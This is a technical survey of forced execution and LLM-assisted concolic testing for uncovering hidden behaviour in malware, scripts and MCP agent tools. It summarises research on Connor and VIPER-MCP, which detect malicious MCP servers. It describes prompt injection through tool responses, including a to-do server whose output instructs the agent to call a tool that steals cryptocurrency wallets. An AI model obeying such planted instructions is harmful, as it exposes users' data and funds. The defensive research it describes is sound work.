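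Not every new path reveals a hidden harmful action. Some samples check whether another copy of themselves is already running, and exit if so. If the ordinary run has already shown the harmful behaviour, exploring the other side of the branch adds only the exit. In other cases, the new path was important. The Kriz virus, for example, installs itself and stops if a particular file is missing, and does harm only when the file is present. A sandbox that starts fresh each time would record only the installation.

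### `sync` with snapshots

Suppose a tester runs the invented `sync` tool under such an analyser, in "copy" mode on the 15th, with empty storage. The analyser labels the mode, the date and the number of remote copies.

1. The tool uploads its changes and reaches the mode check, where the analyser takes a snapshot. The check fails, and the tool returns "done".
2. The analyser goes back and changes the mode to "mirror" wherever it appears. The tool reaches the date check, which leads to a second snapshot, and finishes without deleting anything.
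3. The analyser goes back and changes the day to 1. The tool looks for copies, which leads to a third snapshot, and finds none.
4. The analyser goes back and changes the number of copies to 1. The tool tries to delete a copy.

The tool uploads only once, because the upload comes before the first snapshot. A system that restarts the tool for each path would upload four times.

In practice, the tester could avoid nonlinear calculations by labelling the results of `today` and `remote_copies` instead of the raw data. Programs often work out the day of the month from a count of seconds using division and remainders, which are not linear. The storage service's reply probably arrives encrypted, and decryption is not linear either.

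The call count in the Deadbugz server doesn't inherit a label from any input, so the analyser wouldn't take a snapshot at that check unless the tester labelled the counter by hand.

### X-Force: giving up consistency

Moser and colleagues suggested that when their solver could not handle a calculation, the analyser could change the tested value without updating the related values. They expected this to reach more code, but the tester would no longer know which input leads there, and the program might crash or do something it could not do in a real run.

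*X-Force* (Peng, Deng and colleagues, 2014) applied this idea to compiled programs. X-Force first runs a program on random input, then runs it again with a few branches forced. The main difficulty is that a forced program often needs data it never prepared. For example, if X-Force pushes a program past a failed attempt to open a file, the program may try to read the file's contents from an invalid memory address. X-Force then allocates some memory, changes the invalid address to point there, and corrects any other addresses the program had calculated from it. The researchers had first tried ending the run at such errors, but the errors were too common. Skipping the faulty instructions only led to more errors.

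The X-Force paper tests the tool on 12 programs from SPEC, a standard benchmark collection, and compares it with ordinary runs on all the inputs that SPEC supplies. The results selected here show the range, as percentages of the instructions that IDA Pro, a program for reading compiled code, found in each program.

| Program | Instructions found | Reached by ordinary runs | Reached by X-Force |
|---|---|---|---|
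| gap (algebra system) | 113,410 | 33% | 97% |
| twolf (circuit layout) | 46,556 | 43% | 90% |
| gcc (compiler) | 310,277 | 51% | 73% |
| perlbmk (Perl interpreter) | 132,264 | 42% | 25% |

In 11 of the 12 programs, X-Force reached all the code that the ordinary runs had reached, and more. The exception was the Perl interpreter, whose behaviour depends on a detailed structure it builds from the script. Forcing branches did not build enough of these structures. An agent tool that interprets a complicated document or query could pose the same problem.

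You, Zhang and colleagues later ran X-Force on the same 12 benchmarks with a simpler search, and report in *PMP* that it covered 82.7% of instructions on average. This time it covered 89% of the Perl interpreter but only 48% of gcc, so coverage of any one program depends heavily on the set-up. Their own system, PMP, covered 83.8% on average and completed runs 84 times as fast. It fills a block of memory with usable addresses before the run, so it doesn't have to track and repair addresses during the run. Speed was a problem for X-Force, which took two days to explore gcc.

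Forced execution can also continue from where a fuzzer stops. Ning and Zhang (2018), in *DexLego*, tried this on five open-source Android apps. A fuzzer alone covered 32% of instructions and 20% of branches, and forcing the branches it had missed raised coverage to 82% and 78%. Some of the remaining code was dead, meaning nothing in the app called it.

### Commands from a server that no longer answers

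One of the malware samples that Peng and colleagues examined waits for numbered commands from its operator's server. The server was inactive by the time they tested the sample. The malware also uses its own algorithm to decode each command, which they considered infeasible for a solver to reverse.

The malware uses the command number to choose a branch, so X-Force could force each branch in turn without the server or the algorithm. After 800 runs, which took about five hours, it had revealed several actions that other analysts had not reported in an earlier investigation, including one that deletes every file on the disk. Peng and colleagues suspect the server sent only some of its commands during that investigation.

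Across the ten malware samples in the experiment, X-Force recorded 3,870 places where the code called a library function, compared with 1,093 in ordinary runs. Programs often open files or contact servers through library calls, so these places indicate possible side effects better than line coverage does. X-Force skipped some calls, including those to the function that deletes files, so the trace showed the attempted deletions but the files survived.

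### JSForce: one more switched condition per run

Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *JSForce*, adapted forced execution to JavaScript in order to find malicious code in web pages and PDF files. Such code often runs only in a particular version of a browser or plug-in, and testers cannot install every combination. JSForce explores a script in the following way:

1. It runs the script without forcing anything, and records each condition the script meets and the side it takes.
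2. For each condition whose other side has not run, it schedules a new run that switches this condition.
3. If a forced run meets further conditions with an untried side, JSForce schedules runs that keep the earlier switches and add one more.

JSForce switches a condition by rewriting the branch so that both sides contain the same code. The script still evaluates the condition, but the result doesn't affect which code runs.

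A forced script can easily refer to something that does not exist, and the resulting error would normally stop the script. JSForce creates a fake object in place of the missing one and infers its type from how the script uses it. The object becomes a number if the script adds 1 to it, or a function if the script calls it. The function accepts any arguments and returns another fake object.

Whether the harmful code runs can depend on the type chosen for an undefined variable. In one example, a script divides an undefined variable by two and uses the result as the starting value of a loop. If the variable were replaced with an ordinary empty object, the result would be "not a number" and JavaScript would skip the loop. JSForce supplies a number, so the loop runs and fills memory with attack code, which a detector can recognise. In a test on 106,018 recent web pages, JSForce led to 20,649 detections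 with this type inference and 8,677 without it.

Scripts can also postpone a function until a timer expires or the user clicks something. JSForce calls every such function as soon as the current run ends. This would help trigger the delayed write failures in one of the NuGet packages, if the package uses a timer. If it compares clock readings instead, forcing the outcome of the comparison would have the same effect.

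### Twenty extra runs instead of a million

The number of runs this search needs grows linearly with the length of the script. For the program with 20 independent branches and 1,048,576 paths, 20 runs after the first are enough to take the other side of every branch. At one run per second, the search takes 21 seconds instead of twelve days.

The 21 runs cover all 40 branch outcomes but leave 1,048,555 paths untested. Suppose one branch changes a tool's action from "upload" to "delete", and a later branch sends the request. If neither condition holds in the first run, a linear search may switch each one in a separate run but never both in the same run. One run would then prepare a deletion without sending it, and another would send an upload. X-Force has more thorough searches, but Peng and colleagues found them practical only for small parts of a program.

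A linear search can even miss whole sections of code. You et al. found an example in gcc, where a function checks two arguments with the same helper, which ends the program if an argument is empty. With no input, the first check ends the program. The search then forces the program past the first check, and the second check ends it instead. Both sides of the helper's branch have now run, so the search counts the branch as covered and never gets past the second check. The search could fail in the same way on agent tools that validate all their arguments with one shared function. JSForce would probably get past both checks, because it rewrites the helper's branch for the entire run, but it could not then accept one argument and reject the other.

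### Detection and running time

Hu and colleagues combined JSForce with jsunpack, an existing detector of malicious JavaScript, without changing the detector's rules. They tested the combination on samples from public malware collections.

| Samples | Total | Detected by jsunpack alone | Detected with JSForce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 172,995 | 2,443 | 21,006 |
| PDF files | 23,509 | 6,338 | 6,645 |

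Adding JSForce to jsunpack increased detections in web pages more than eightfold, and the combination missed nothing that jsunpack had detected by itself. The gain for PDF files was small, mainly because most of the files were old and jsunpack already had signatures for many of them. On 47,592 pages from popular websites, the combination raised nine false alarms, all of which the researchers traced to a loose rule in jsunpack.

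Even with JSForce, the detector flagged only 12% of the pages in the malicious set. JSForce normally explores all the branches it can find before it stops analysing a page, so many of the misses may be due to jsunpack's rules. Forcing code to run is of little use in a test if the oracle doesn't recognise what the run reveals.

Hu and colleagues do not report what share of the code JSForce executed, and their figures for the number of paths are hard to reconcile. They write that more than 96% of detections took a single path, but also that 98% of the samples only JSForce could detect involved at least two. Those samples made up most of the detections, so the two figures can hardly both be right unless the first leaves out the initial, unforced run.

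For web pages in which JSForce found nothing, the paper gives two different average times, 12 and 16 seconds. Jsunpack alone took about one second. JSForce's speed seems acceptable for testing a single agent tool, and many MCP servers use JavaScript, but JSForce's reported results cover only web pages and PDF files.

### Effects that no input can cause

The main objection to forced execution is that it can take *infeasible paths*, which no real input or environment would produce. In the variant of `sync` whose deletion requires the mode to be both "mirror" and "copy", the 2007 analyser's solver would find the contradiction, but forced execution could still reach the deletion and record it.

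Running infeasible paths can also hide real behaviour. Hu and colleagues compare JSForce with Rozzle, an earlier system that ran both sides of certain branches within a single run. With Rozzle, one detector found 11,559 malicious samples instead of 1,662, but it missed 484 of the original 1,662 because errors on infeasible paths stopped the scripts before they reached the harmful code. JSForce avoids this loss by starting with an unforced run.

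Peng and colleagues accept that X-Force can produce invalid results, but argue that such results should be uncommon. X-Force switches only branches that depend on the program's input, and only a few of those in any run. In gcc, it switched an average of 13 out of nearly 30,000 branches. Many of the switched branches check whether a file opened or an argument was present, conditions a real user could easily arrange. The argument is plausible, but the researchers left measuring how many forced paths were feasible for future work.

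Wei You and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They recorded each link between an instruction that stored a value and a later one that read it, and checked whether both treated the value as the same type of data. A mismatch means the link is false. With X-Force, 19.6% of the links were mismatched, compared with 2.6% for PMP. These figures measure how often the forced program mixed up unrelated data, not how many reported side effects are false. They do suggest that an X-Force trace can contain a fair amount of nonsense, and that careful handling of memory can remove much of it.

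Testers can answer the objection in practice by treating a forced effect as a lead and trying to confirm it. For the original `sync` tool, starting from "copy" mode on the 15th with empty storage, forced execution reaches the deletion function after three extra runs. It switches the mode check, then the date check as well, then also the check for copies. The actual mode, date and storage are unchanged in the last run. The trace will show a deletion if the function sends one request to delete everything stored for the folder, but if it goes through the list of copies and deletes them one by one, no deletion appears because the list is empty, even though the run has covered the line.

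Either way, the tester now has a list of the three conditions to set up for an ordinary run. A solver can help find values that meet them, as in MineSweeper. If the deletion happens in that run, without forcing, it is real behaviour and not a side effect of forcing the branch. SkillSentry uses a replay to confirm effects in agent skills.

An effect seen on a forced path may be real even if the tester can't confirm it in an ordinary run. The xz Utils backdoor, for example, ordinarily requires a signature that only the attacker could produce. A tester can safely dismiss a forced path only after showing that its conditions contradict each other.

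### Treefix: inventing the missing values

A language model can supply realistic values in place of JSForce's fake objects. *Treefix* (Souza and Pradel, 2025) uses one to run fragments of Python code that refer to variables and functions defined elsewhere. The model writes a *prefix*, a few lines placed before the fragment that create whatever is missing. Treefix does not force the fragment's branches, so the code inside a branch runs only if the invented values satisfy its condition.

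Treefix first gives the model the fragment and a list of undefined names. If the fragment then stops with an error, Treefix sends the model the error message and prompts it for a corrected prefix. Finally, Treefix marks the lines that have not run and prompts the model for values that would reach them.

In the researchers' example, a fragment looks up a function, calls it to get an email address, and checks whether the address contains "@". The model first supplies a function that takes the wrong number of arguments. The corrected version runs 60% of the lines. Three more prefixes cover the rest: in one the address lacks "@", in another the function is missing, and in the third the function raises an error. An earlier system, which used the letter "a" for every piece of text, ran only 30% of the lines.

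Souza and Pradel tested Treefix with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 1,000 functions from open-source projects and 462 snippets from the programming forum Stack Overflow.

| Lines covered | Open-source functions | Stack Overflow snippets |
|---|---|---|
| Without any prefix | 4% | 43% |
| SelfPiCo, the best earlier system | 59% | 75% |
| Treefix, best single prefix | 76% | 72% |
| Treefix, several prefixes | 84% | 82% |

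On average, each function cost 43 cents and took 19 seconds. With a smaller model, coverage of the functions fell to 79%, but the cost fell to less than two cents.

These figures are for fragments that average eight to ten lines. Running 84% of a ten-line function with invented values is much easier than running 84% of a server, where each value has to come from somewhere in the program or its surroundings. Ning and Zhang's 82% was harder to achieve because they measured it on complete apps, although their method could ignore conditions and Treefix could not.

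For `sync`, Treefix could probably cover all six lines of the body. The model would set the mode to "mirror" and write a `today` function that returns the first of the month and a `remote_copies` function that returns a made-up file. This prefix would be a readable description of the trigger, which a tester could recreate with the real tool. But if the tester gave Treefix only the body, the model would also have to invent `delete_remote_copies`. The invented function might do nothing, and the run would then reach 100% line coverage without attempting a deletion.

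## ConcoLixir: a language model and a constraint solver on Python code

Treefix uses a language model to invent whatever a fragment of code is missing. ConcoLixir, published in June 2026, works on complete Python functions and uses a language model to propose arguments for them. It runs each proposal, and a constraint solver then looks for variations that reach more code. Chen, Hong and Yu (2026) report in *Concolixir* that the combination covered more lines on average than the solver alone in all three of their test suites.

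### The concolic loop and where it stalls

ConcoLixir extends PyCT, an existing tool for concolic (concrete and symbolic) execution. PyCT replaces each argument with a *proxy*, an object that holds a real value together with a formula for it, and runs the function. When the run reaches a branch that depends on a proxy, PyCT adds the condition to a pool of constraints. It then takes a constraint from the pool, negates it, and uses the CVC5 solver to look for argument values for the next run.

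The loop ends when the runs have covered the whole function, the pool is empty, or PyCT reaches its limit on iterations.

Chen and colleagues describe three ways in which this loop stalls on Python code. The most basic is that a library function may accept a proxy but return a plain value. For example, if a username check passes the name through a text operation that PyCT doesn't support, the result has no formula. Later branches that depend on that result add nothing to the pool, so the solver never works on them.

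In other cases the formula remains intact, but the solver can't solve it. Regular expressions, JSON parsing, base64 decoding and hashes often produce such formulas. Sometimes the solver keeps finding valid inputs that only run code earlier inputs already covered.

*Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes limits in two other Python tools: CrossHair requires type annotations on every argument, which real code often lacks, and PyExSMT cannot handle external function calls, classes or exceptions.

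### When ConcoLixir calls the model

ConcoLixir first examines the function's code and any functions it calls within the same project. It then builds a prompt containing the source with line numbers, the parameter types, up to 50 possible paths, and the conditions and constants that appear in branches. For the invented `sync` tool, the prompt would include the word "mirror" and the check for the first of the month. The model returns a list of argument sets, called *seeds* as in fuzzing. ConcoLixir discards anything it cannot parse and runs the function on the remaining seeds with proxies, so that the branches they reach can add constraints to the pool.

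Once the loop has started, the solver always goes first. ConcoLixir calls the model again only in two situations:

- **The solver returns "unknown" or an error.** The new prompt contains the code and the lines that no run has covered. It does not ask the model to solve the failed formula, only to propose an input that might reach those lines.
- **Several iterations in a row have covered nothing new.** The threshold in the experiments was five. ConcoLixir empties the pool and prompts the model with the uncovered lines, the paths that lead to them and the inputs it has recently tried. If the answer covers no new line, the loop ends.

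When the solver proves that a path condition has no solution, ConcoLixir skips the path without calling the model. After the loop, it makes up to three more attempts at the remaining lines. After each successful attempt, it runs up to 20 further rounds with the solver.

ConcoLixir counts a line as covered only if a real run reached it, so a wrong suggestion from the model only wastes time.

### Two functions from the paper

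One of the functions that Chen and colleagues wrote for their experiments uses regular expressions to search text for phone numbers, email addresses, dates, IP addresses and unique identifiers. The solver alone covered 31.6% of the function's lines and stopped after 0.3 seconds, presumably because it had no usable constraints left.

A language model can easily write a sentence that contains an email address. The seeds alone covered 100% of the function in all ten trials. The combination also reached 100%, so the solver added no coverage.

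Another function goes through a list of transactions, keeps a running balance and looks for anomalies. The solver alone covered 46.2%, the seeds alone 70.8%, and the combination 91.5%. The gain of 20.7 points over the seeds alone came from what ConcoLixir did after running them, which includes both the solver's work and later calls to the model. The figures for this function don't separate the two.

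### Results on 119 functions

The researchers used three suites of functions. They designed the 22 functions in the controlled suite themselves, each around a particular difficulty. The real-world suite has 22 functions from six Python libraries, for tasks such as parsing web addresses and phone numbers. A program selected the 75 functions in the library suite from a number theory package and PyYAML, which reads configuration files.

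| Suite | Solver and model | Solver alone | Model's seeds alone | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 93.2% | 84.6% | 81.7% | 0.065 |
| Real-world | 72.2% | 57.0% | 61.9% | 0.00005 |
| Library | 78.7% | 61.7% | 77.3% | 0.0000004 |

The percentages are mean line coverage over ten trials. The p-value comes from a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the combination with the solver alone, function by function. It is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the combination if there were no real difference. For the controlled suite, it is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. That suite's average gain of 8.6 points also depends a lot on the function with the regular expressions, and would be 5.8 without that function.

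On the library suite, the full system's gain over the solver is large and unlikely to be due to chance, but almost all of it could have come from the seeds. Running the seeds without a solver gave 77.3%, only 1.4 points less than the full system. In a separate rerun, the full system led the seeds by 8.3 points. Chen and colleagues do not explain why the two gaps differ, so it is hard to tell how much the solver contributed on these functions.

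All versions had a limit of 50 iterations in the main loop, 15 seconds per formula and 90 seconds for each process running a function. ConcoLixir could exceed the 50 iterations, because its three attempts after the loop allow up to 60 more rounds with the solver. It also took longer, averaging 35 seconds per function on the real-world suite, compared with 1.9 seconds for the solver-only version. A longer time limit would therefore probably not have helped the solver-only version much.

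The model was a small one from July 2024, GPT-4o mini, and all 1,190 runs together cost $1.63.

CrossHair averaged only 20.5% on the real-world suite, but the researchers counted runs that timed out as zero, and 55% of runs did. The average therefore reflects CrossHair's speed under these limits more than what it can eventually reach.

### When the model gets in the way

In the controlled suite, the combination did worse than the solver alone on three functions. The solver alone had covered all three completely.

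| Function | Solver and model | Solver alone | Model's seeds alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass index and risk category | 86.7% | 100% | 78.9% |
| Access permissions | 77.0% | 100% | 36.0% |
| Shipping rates | 87.5% | 100% | 56.7% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to the order of exploration. The seeds looked plausible but failed the functions' first checks, and ConcoLixir used some of its limited iterations following them up. Emptying the pool after a stall may have contributed, since it discards constraints the solver would otherwise have reached.

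The combination gained nothing on five more functions because the solver had already covered every line. On average, it covered less than the solver alone on purely numeric functions (95.6% against 100%) and on a mixed group that includes the access and shipping functions. Where the solver alone covered at least 85% of a function, the combination's coverage was on average 0.7 points lower in the controlled suite and 0.6 points higher in the library suite.

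A simple remedy is to run the solver alone first, then ConcoLixir, and keep the inputs from both. Going by the published figures for the controlled suite, this would cover at least 95.4% on average and take about 35 seconds per function.

The calls during a stall may be more useful than the seeds on such code. In the rerun, a version that called the model only when coverage had stalled, or after the loop, gained 10.6 points on the controlled suite, compared with 9.5 for the full system. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it fits the explanation that seeds can send the search in the wrong direction. On the real-world suite, each kind of call gained about nine points by itself, and the full system gained 13.

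### LLM-C: choosing the next path in Java

ConcoLixir uses the model when the solver is stuck, while LLM-C, a system for Java from January 2026, involves it earlier. *Hybrid Concolic Testing with Large Language Models for Guided Path Exploration* (Eslamimehr, 2026) describes LLM-C's loop, in which GPT-5.1 reads the code and ranks the unexplored branches by how likely they are to reveal a bug or new behaviour. The solver then works on the highest-ranked branch. If it fails, the model suggests a simpler constraint, and if that fails too, the model writes a complete input.

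Unlike ConcoLixir, LLM-C also does this when the solver has proved that a path is impossible. The altered constraint may then have a solution, but for a different path. LLM-C runs every input on the real program, so it records the path that the input actually takes.

Eslamimehr tested LLM-C on ten synthetic programs for one hour each. LLM-C covered 91.3% of branches on average, compared with 75.6% for the same concolic engine without the model, 68.9% for a genetic algorithm and 45.2% for random testing. It also made 43% fewer solver calls than the plain engine and had 80% fewer solver timeouts.

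These are large differences, but the paper gives only a single average for each method, without the spread between runs or a significance test. Its results for a more realistic program, which processes financial transactions, contradict each other. According to the table, the plain engine had covered 62.3% of branches after an hour, but according to the text it reached 80% in 55 minutes. At least one of these figures must be wrong, so the 85.7% reported for LLM-C on this program is hard to interpret.

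### What to leave to the solver

Some systems let the model do nearly all the reasoning, which seems to work only on short problems. Wang and colleagues gave 14 models a complete path through a Python program and asked for an input that follows it exactly. The best model succeeded on 65.6% of 509 paths, which averaged 103 branching statements each. On paths with more than 50 branch conditions, even the strongest models were usually right less than 40% of the time.

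The experiments with Gordian, in which a model writes helper code for the solver, show a similar pattern. Bouras and Mechtaev compared it with the plain solver-based engine KLEE and with ConcoLLMic, which replaces the solver with language model agents. Of 53 small logic bombs, KLEE triggered at most 39.6%, ConcoLLMic 66.0% and Gordian 94.3%. On a real mathematical library, KLEE covered 70% of lines and Gordian 90%, but ConcoLLMic covered at most 31%. A solver is much better than a language model at keeping track of long chains of numerical conditions that must all hold at once.

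NeuroTestGen, a system for Java, uses a solver for paths that depend only on numbers and a language model for paths that involve objects, text or library calls. Zhang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROTESTGEN*, classified about 81% of the paths in 14 Java projects as the second type. If agent tools are similar, a solver limited to numbers would not help with most of their paths.

The benefit of adding a solver may shrink as models improve. Zhang and colleagues compared NeuroTestGen with Panta, which gives a model feedback about coverage but has no solver. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, Panta covered 70.9% of lines and NeuroTestGen covered 75.9%. With the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, they covered 91.7% and 92.9%. ConcoLixir's results come from a model even older than Claude 3.5 Haiku, so a current model might well produce better seeds and leave the solver less to do, though Chen and colleagues did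 not test this.

### Why the scores cannot be ranked

ConcoLixir's 93.2% can't be compared directly with LLM-C's 91.3%, because ConcoLixir's figure is line coverage of Python functions and LLM-C's is branch coverage of Java programs. The models and time limits were also different. Line and branch coverage can differ even on the same code, as they did for `sync`.

Branch coverage can depend far more on the programs being tested than on the method used to generate the tests. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had the same 12 models write tests for two sets of Python code. The tests covered 82% of branches in solutions to programming puzzles, but only 30% in complex functions from real projects.

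A score also depends on which tests the researchers count. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues, 2026) compared ten model configurations on 100 Python classes, and measured coverage only where the tests ran successfully. With one of the prompts, DeepSeek Reasoner covered 94.6% of branches and GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning covered 92.0%, but DeepSeek's tests ran for 23 classes and GPT-5.2's for 84. If failures counted as zero, the scores would be about 22% and 77%. Median line coverage was 100% for every configuration, so it could not distinguish them.

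A high average can also hide a consistent gap. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, checked which special values were used as arguments in Java tests written by four models, including GPT-5.4. The tests tried both true and false in more than 93% of applicable cases, but an empty value in only 39%, a missing value in 35% and a negative number in 24%. If an agent's cleanup tool treats an empty folder name as "all folders", a model that writes only sensible folder names would never trigger the deletion of everything.

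The same tests were weak on error handling. When Shi and colleagues emptied the error-handling blocks, the tests detected the change in only about 10% of cases. Some tests may have run these blocks without checking the result, so the figure does not measure coverage. But it is another sign that models mostly test normal use, whereas many dormant paths handle errors.

### Conditions that are not arguments

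ConcoLixir would immediately find "mirror" for the `sync` tool, but on most days it would get no further. The date check compares a plain value from the clock with 1, so it adds no constraint to the pool. The model's prompt includes the condition, but the model can only set `folder` and `mode`. After one unsuccessful suggestion, ConcoLixir would stop, having covered four of the six lines without triggering the deletion.

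A tester could get around this by writing a wrapper function with two more arguments, the day and the number of remote copies. The wrapper would replace `today` and `remote_copies` with versions that return these values, and then call `sync`. PyCT could then record constraints on both, and the solver could find a day of 1 and at least one copy. The tester would still need to know which outside values matter, as with the trigger types in MineSweeper. Bailey and Nicholas suggest that a language model could do part of this work by predicting how system calls and library functions would respond.

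Side effects are also a problem because ConcoLixir runs each input twice, once with proxies to collect constraints and once with ordinary values to measure coverage. If the first run deletes the remote copies, the second has none to delete, and the coverage report shows the deletion as not covered. The tester would have to restore the storage between the two runs and record the side effects separately.

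None of these experiments used code whose author was trying to hide a trigger. The functions in ConcoLixir's suites have descriptive names and ordinary purposes, which probably helps a model guess suitable inputs. The logic bombs in Gordian's benchmark are puzzles for solvers. The results therefore apply best to legitimate tools with rarely used branches.

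## Connor and VIPER-MCP: test requests written by a model and sent through an agent

ConcoLixir passes its arguments straight to a function, but in normal use an agent chooses a tool and its arguments after reading a request in plain language. Connor and VIPER-MCP, both from 2026, therefore test MCP servers by writing requests and sending them through an agent. Connor looks for malicious servers and bases its requests on what each tool is supposed to do, while VIPER-MCP looks for accidental security flaws and bases its requests on the code.

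### From a request to a tool call

Suppose a tester wants to trigger the deletion in the invented `sync` tool and sends an agent the request "Back up my project folder". The agent may use another tool, such as a general file-copying tool, and then none of the code in `sync` runs. If the agent chooses `sync`, it will probably set `mode` to "copy", because nothing in the request suggests mirroring.

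These chances multiply. If the agent picked `sync` for 60% of requests and set the mode to "mirror" in 10% of those calls, 6% of requests would pass the first check. If each request were sent on a random day, only about one in 500 would also pass the date check.

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent follows the intended route. The system looks for flaws that appear when an agent uses several tools in a row, such as when one tool saves a file that a later tool runs. For each of 200 such chains, a model wrote a step-by-step request, and the researchers sent it to an agent ten times. The agent, which used GPT-5.1, completed the intended chain in 27% of runs. In the others, it skipped steps, passed the wrong values, or needed a file that no earlier step had created. ChainFuzzer then compared each trace with the intended chain and repaired the request, which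 raised the completion rate to 95%. A request for a single tool should be easier to get right, but a tester can't assume that the agent will follow the request.

Coverage of the agent's own program doesn't help much with this problem. *VeriGrey* (2026), a paper on testing agents such as Gemini CLI, notes that higher branch coverage doesn't necessarily mean an agent has shown more kinds of behaviour. The same lines of code can relay very different decisions by the model.

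Testing through an agent still has advantages. With a server like Deadbugz, it can show whether the altered descriptions have any effect. It can also show whether ordinary use could reach a flaw in the code.

### Connor: requests based on the stated purpose

Huang and colleagues present Connor in *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise*. Connor first checks the command that starts the server. A model then reads each tool's description and schema, and separates the tool's stated purpose from any text meant to manipulate the agent.

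Next, the model writes several requests for each tool, using only the tool's name and stated purpose. The requests all ask for the same thing in different styles. One may be a direct order, another may describe a goal or a procedure, and another may mention the tool by name. This variety makes the agent more likely to choose the right tool for at least one request. It does less to vary which branches run inside the tool, because every request has the same aim.

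Connor sends the requests to an agent in a simulated host. Besides the server's tools, the agent has 13 general ones, modelled on those in the Cursor editor, for tasks such as reading files and running commands. After each step, Connor records the tools the agent called and the functions that ran. A second model compares the step with the tool's stated purpose and either allows the step, issues a warning or blocks the server. This model also has the record of earlier steps, so it can connect one tool reading a credential with another sending data out.

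The choice of agent affects what Connor can observe. Huang and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.0 because it was the most easily misled in their earlier experiments. One type of attack put instructions in a tool's response to make the agent misuse the host's general tools. With Sonnet 4.0, this worked in 60% of trials in Cursor but never in Claude Desktop. With GPT-5 in Cursor, it worked in only 3.3%. The agent and the host are in effect part of the path condition, so a tester with a more resistant agent might record nothing unusual from the same server.

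### Reading the branches that did not run

Once Connor has identified which functions ran, it examines their code, including the lines that the run skipped. It extracts statements connected to a function's arguments, to its return value, or to calls to any of 533 listed sensitive functions, such as those that open files or contact the network. It follows calls up to three levels deep. A model then summarises the extracted code and lists the conditions that guard any side effects.

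An ordinary request to `sync` in "copy" mode would be enough for Connor to examine the function. If `delete_remote_copies` uses one of the sensitive functions, the extract should include the deletion and the three checks before it. The model could then report that the tool deletes remote copies in "mirror" mode on the first of the month, even though the run only uploaded files.

Reading the code makes up for missed branches only in functions that Connor has found. It does not help if no request leads to the function or if the harmful code is more than three calls away. Connor also maps the program from the server's own source code, so it would probably miss a date check inside an installed library, such as one of the NuGet packages. The summary is a model's interpretation of what the skipped branch would do, and Connor does not run the branch to confirm it.

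Without the code summaries, Connor's *recall*, the share of malicious servers it detected, fell from 91.1% to 28.4%, or from about 122 to 38 of the 134 malicious servers in the test set. Connor needs the code to understand many of the actions that did happen, as well as those in skipped branches, because its trace lists tool calls and functions but not the files a tool opened or the addresses it contacted. The experiment does not measure these two benefits separately.

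Connor's extracts also save money. Giving the model the tools' full source code produced the same detection scores but raised the model fees for the test set from $48.60 to $139.70. With the extracts, Connor costs about 18 cents per server.

### What Connor detected

Connor's *precision*, the share of flagged servers that were malicious, was 98.4%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 94.6%, compared with 86.2% for the best of three other detectors.

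The test set contained 134 malicious servers and 130 harmless ones from public marketplaces. Huang and colleagues wrote 114 of the malicious servers by combining 19 attack routes with six goals, and took the other 20 from public collections and earlier research. Connor missed nine of those 20, so given its overall score, it can have missed only about three of the 114 that the researchers wrote. Eight of the nine had goals that the researchers had excluded from their definition of an attack, such as returning false information. Connor caught 11 of the other 12 servers from outside sources, which did fit the definition. This is encouraging, but the overall score mostly reflects attacks that Connor's own developers designed.

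The score is also weak evidence of how well Connor finds rare triggers. Twelve of the researchers' servers had harmful code directly in their tools and did not need to manipulate the agent. Their attacks succeeded in every trial with ordinary requests, so a tester would not have had to search for an unusual condition. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Connor may miss harmful code that does not run during testing. Connor may also miss attacks that need a particular sequence of user requests, because it writes its requests for one tool at a time.

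The researchers also ran Connor on 1,672 other servers from the marketplaces. It flagged nine, and manual checks confirmed that two were malicious. One posed as a PDF reader and gave an outsider remote control of the machine. The other offered a to-do list, but its listing tool returned text with an instruction to call a second tool, which searched for cryptocurrency wallets and sent them off the machine. As the paper describes them, neither server delayed its attack until a set date or number of calls.

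Two of the other detectors found the same two servers, but they raised 165 and 577 alerts, so Connor would have saved a reviewer a lot of work. Nobody checked all the servers that Connor did not flag, and the sample excluded servers that needed credentials or other setup, so the number of malicious servers it missed is unknown.

Several of the seven false alarms came from actions the agent took on its own. When a tool that was supposed to preview changes could not find the code it needed, the agent created test files, and Connor flagged this as departing from the tool's purpose. Anyone who tests through an agent has to work out which side effects come from the tool and which come from the agent.

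### VIPER-MCP: requests aimed at a suspicious data flow

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a place in the code where an argument might do damage. It looks for *taint-style* flaws, in which a value from outside reaches a sensitive operation without adequate checks. It covers three kinds, which could let an outsider run commands on the server's machine, make the server contact an address it should not, or reach files outside the permitted folder.

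VIPER-MCP first traces each tool's arguments through the code, without running it, to any sensitive operations they can reach. An alert identifies lines in a file but not the tool an agent would have to call, so a second pass finds the function that contains the suspicious flow and matches it to a tool.

A model then writes four requests in different styles, all aimed at that tool and operation. VIPER-MCP sends them to an agent connected to the running server. It also attaches a monitor to the sensitive function to record whether the test value reaches it, so this record does not depend on the agent's account of what it did.

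### One revision for the tool, another for the argument

Instead of rewarding new coverage, VIPER-MCP favours requests that came close to the suspicious operation. After each run, a model gives two scores from 0 to 10. The first measures whether the agent called the intended tool, and the second measures how far the test value got towards the operation. VIPER-MCP uses them to decide which request to revise next:

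priority = tool score + argument score − penalties

The penalties increase each time VIPER-MCP picks the same request or another one aimed at the same flow, so that it does not spend all its time on one promising attempt.

Suppose one request led to the wrong tool and scored 2 + 0, while another led to the right tool but failed an early check and scored 10 + 4. VIPER-MCP is more likely to continue with the second.

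If a request fails because the agent chose the wrong tool, VIPER-MCP rewrites how the request presents the task but keeps its goal. If the agent chose the right tool but the value did not reach the operation, VIPER-MCP keeps the task and changes only the value or a small detail of the argument. Rewriting everything at once could fix one problem and bring back the other.

Sun and colleagues describe a project-messaging server that required both kinds of revision. By the second round, the agent was reliably choosing the right tool, but it replaced the unusual test value with a normal-looking one before making the call. VIPER-MCP detected the change and revised the argument until the agent sent the intended value. The whole process took five rounds.

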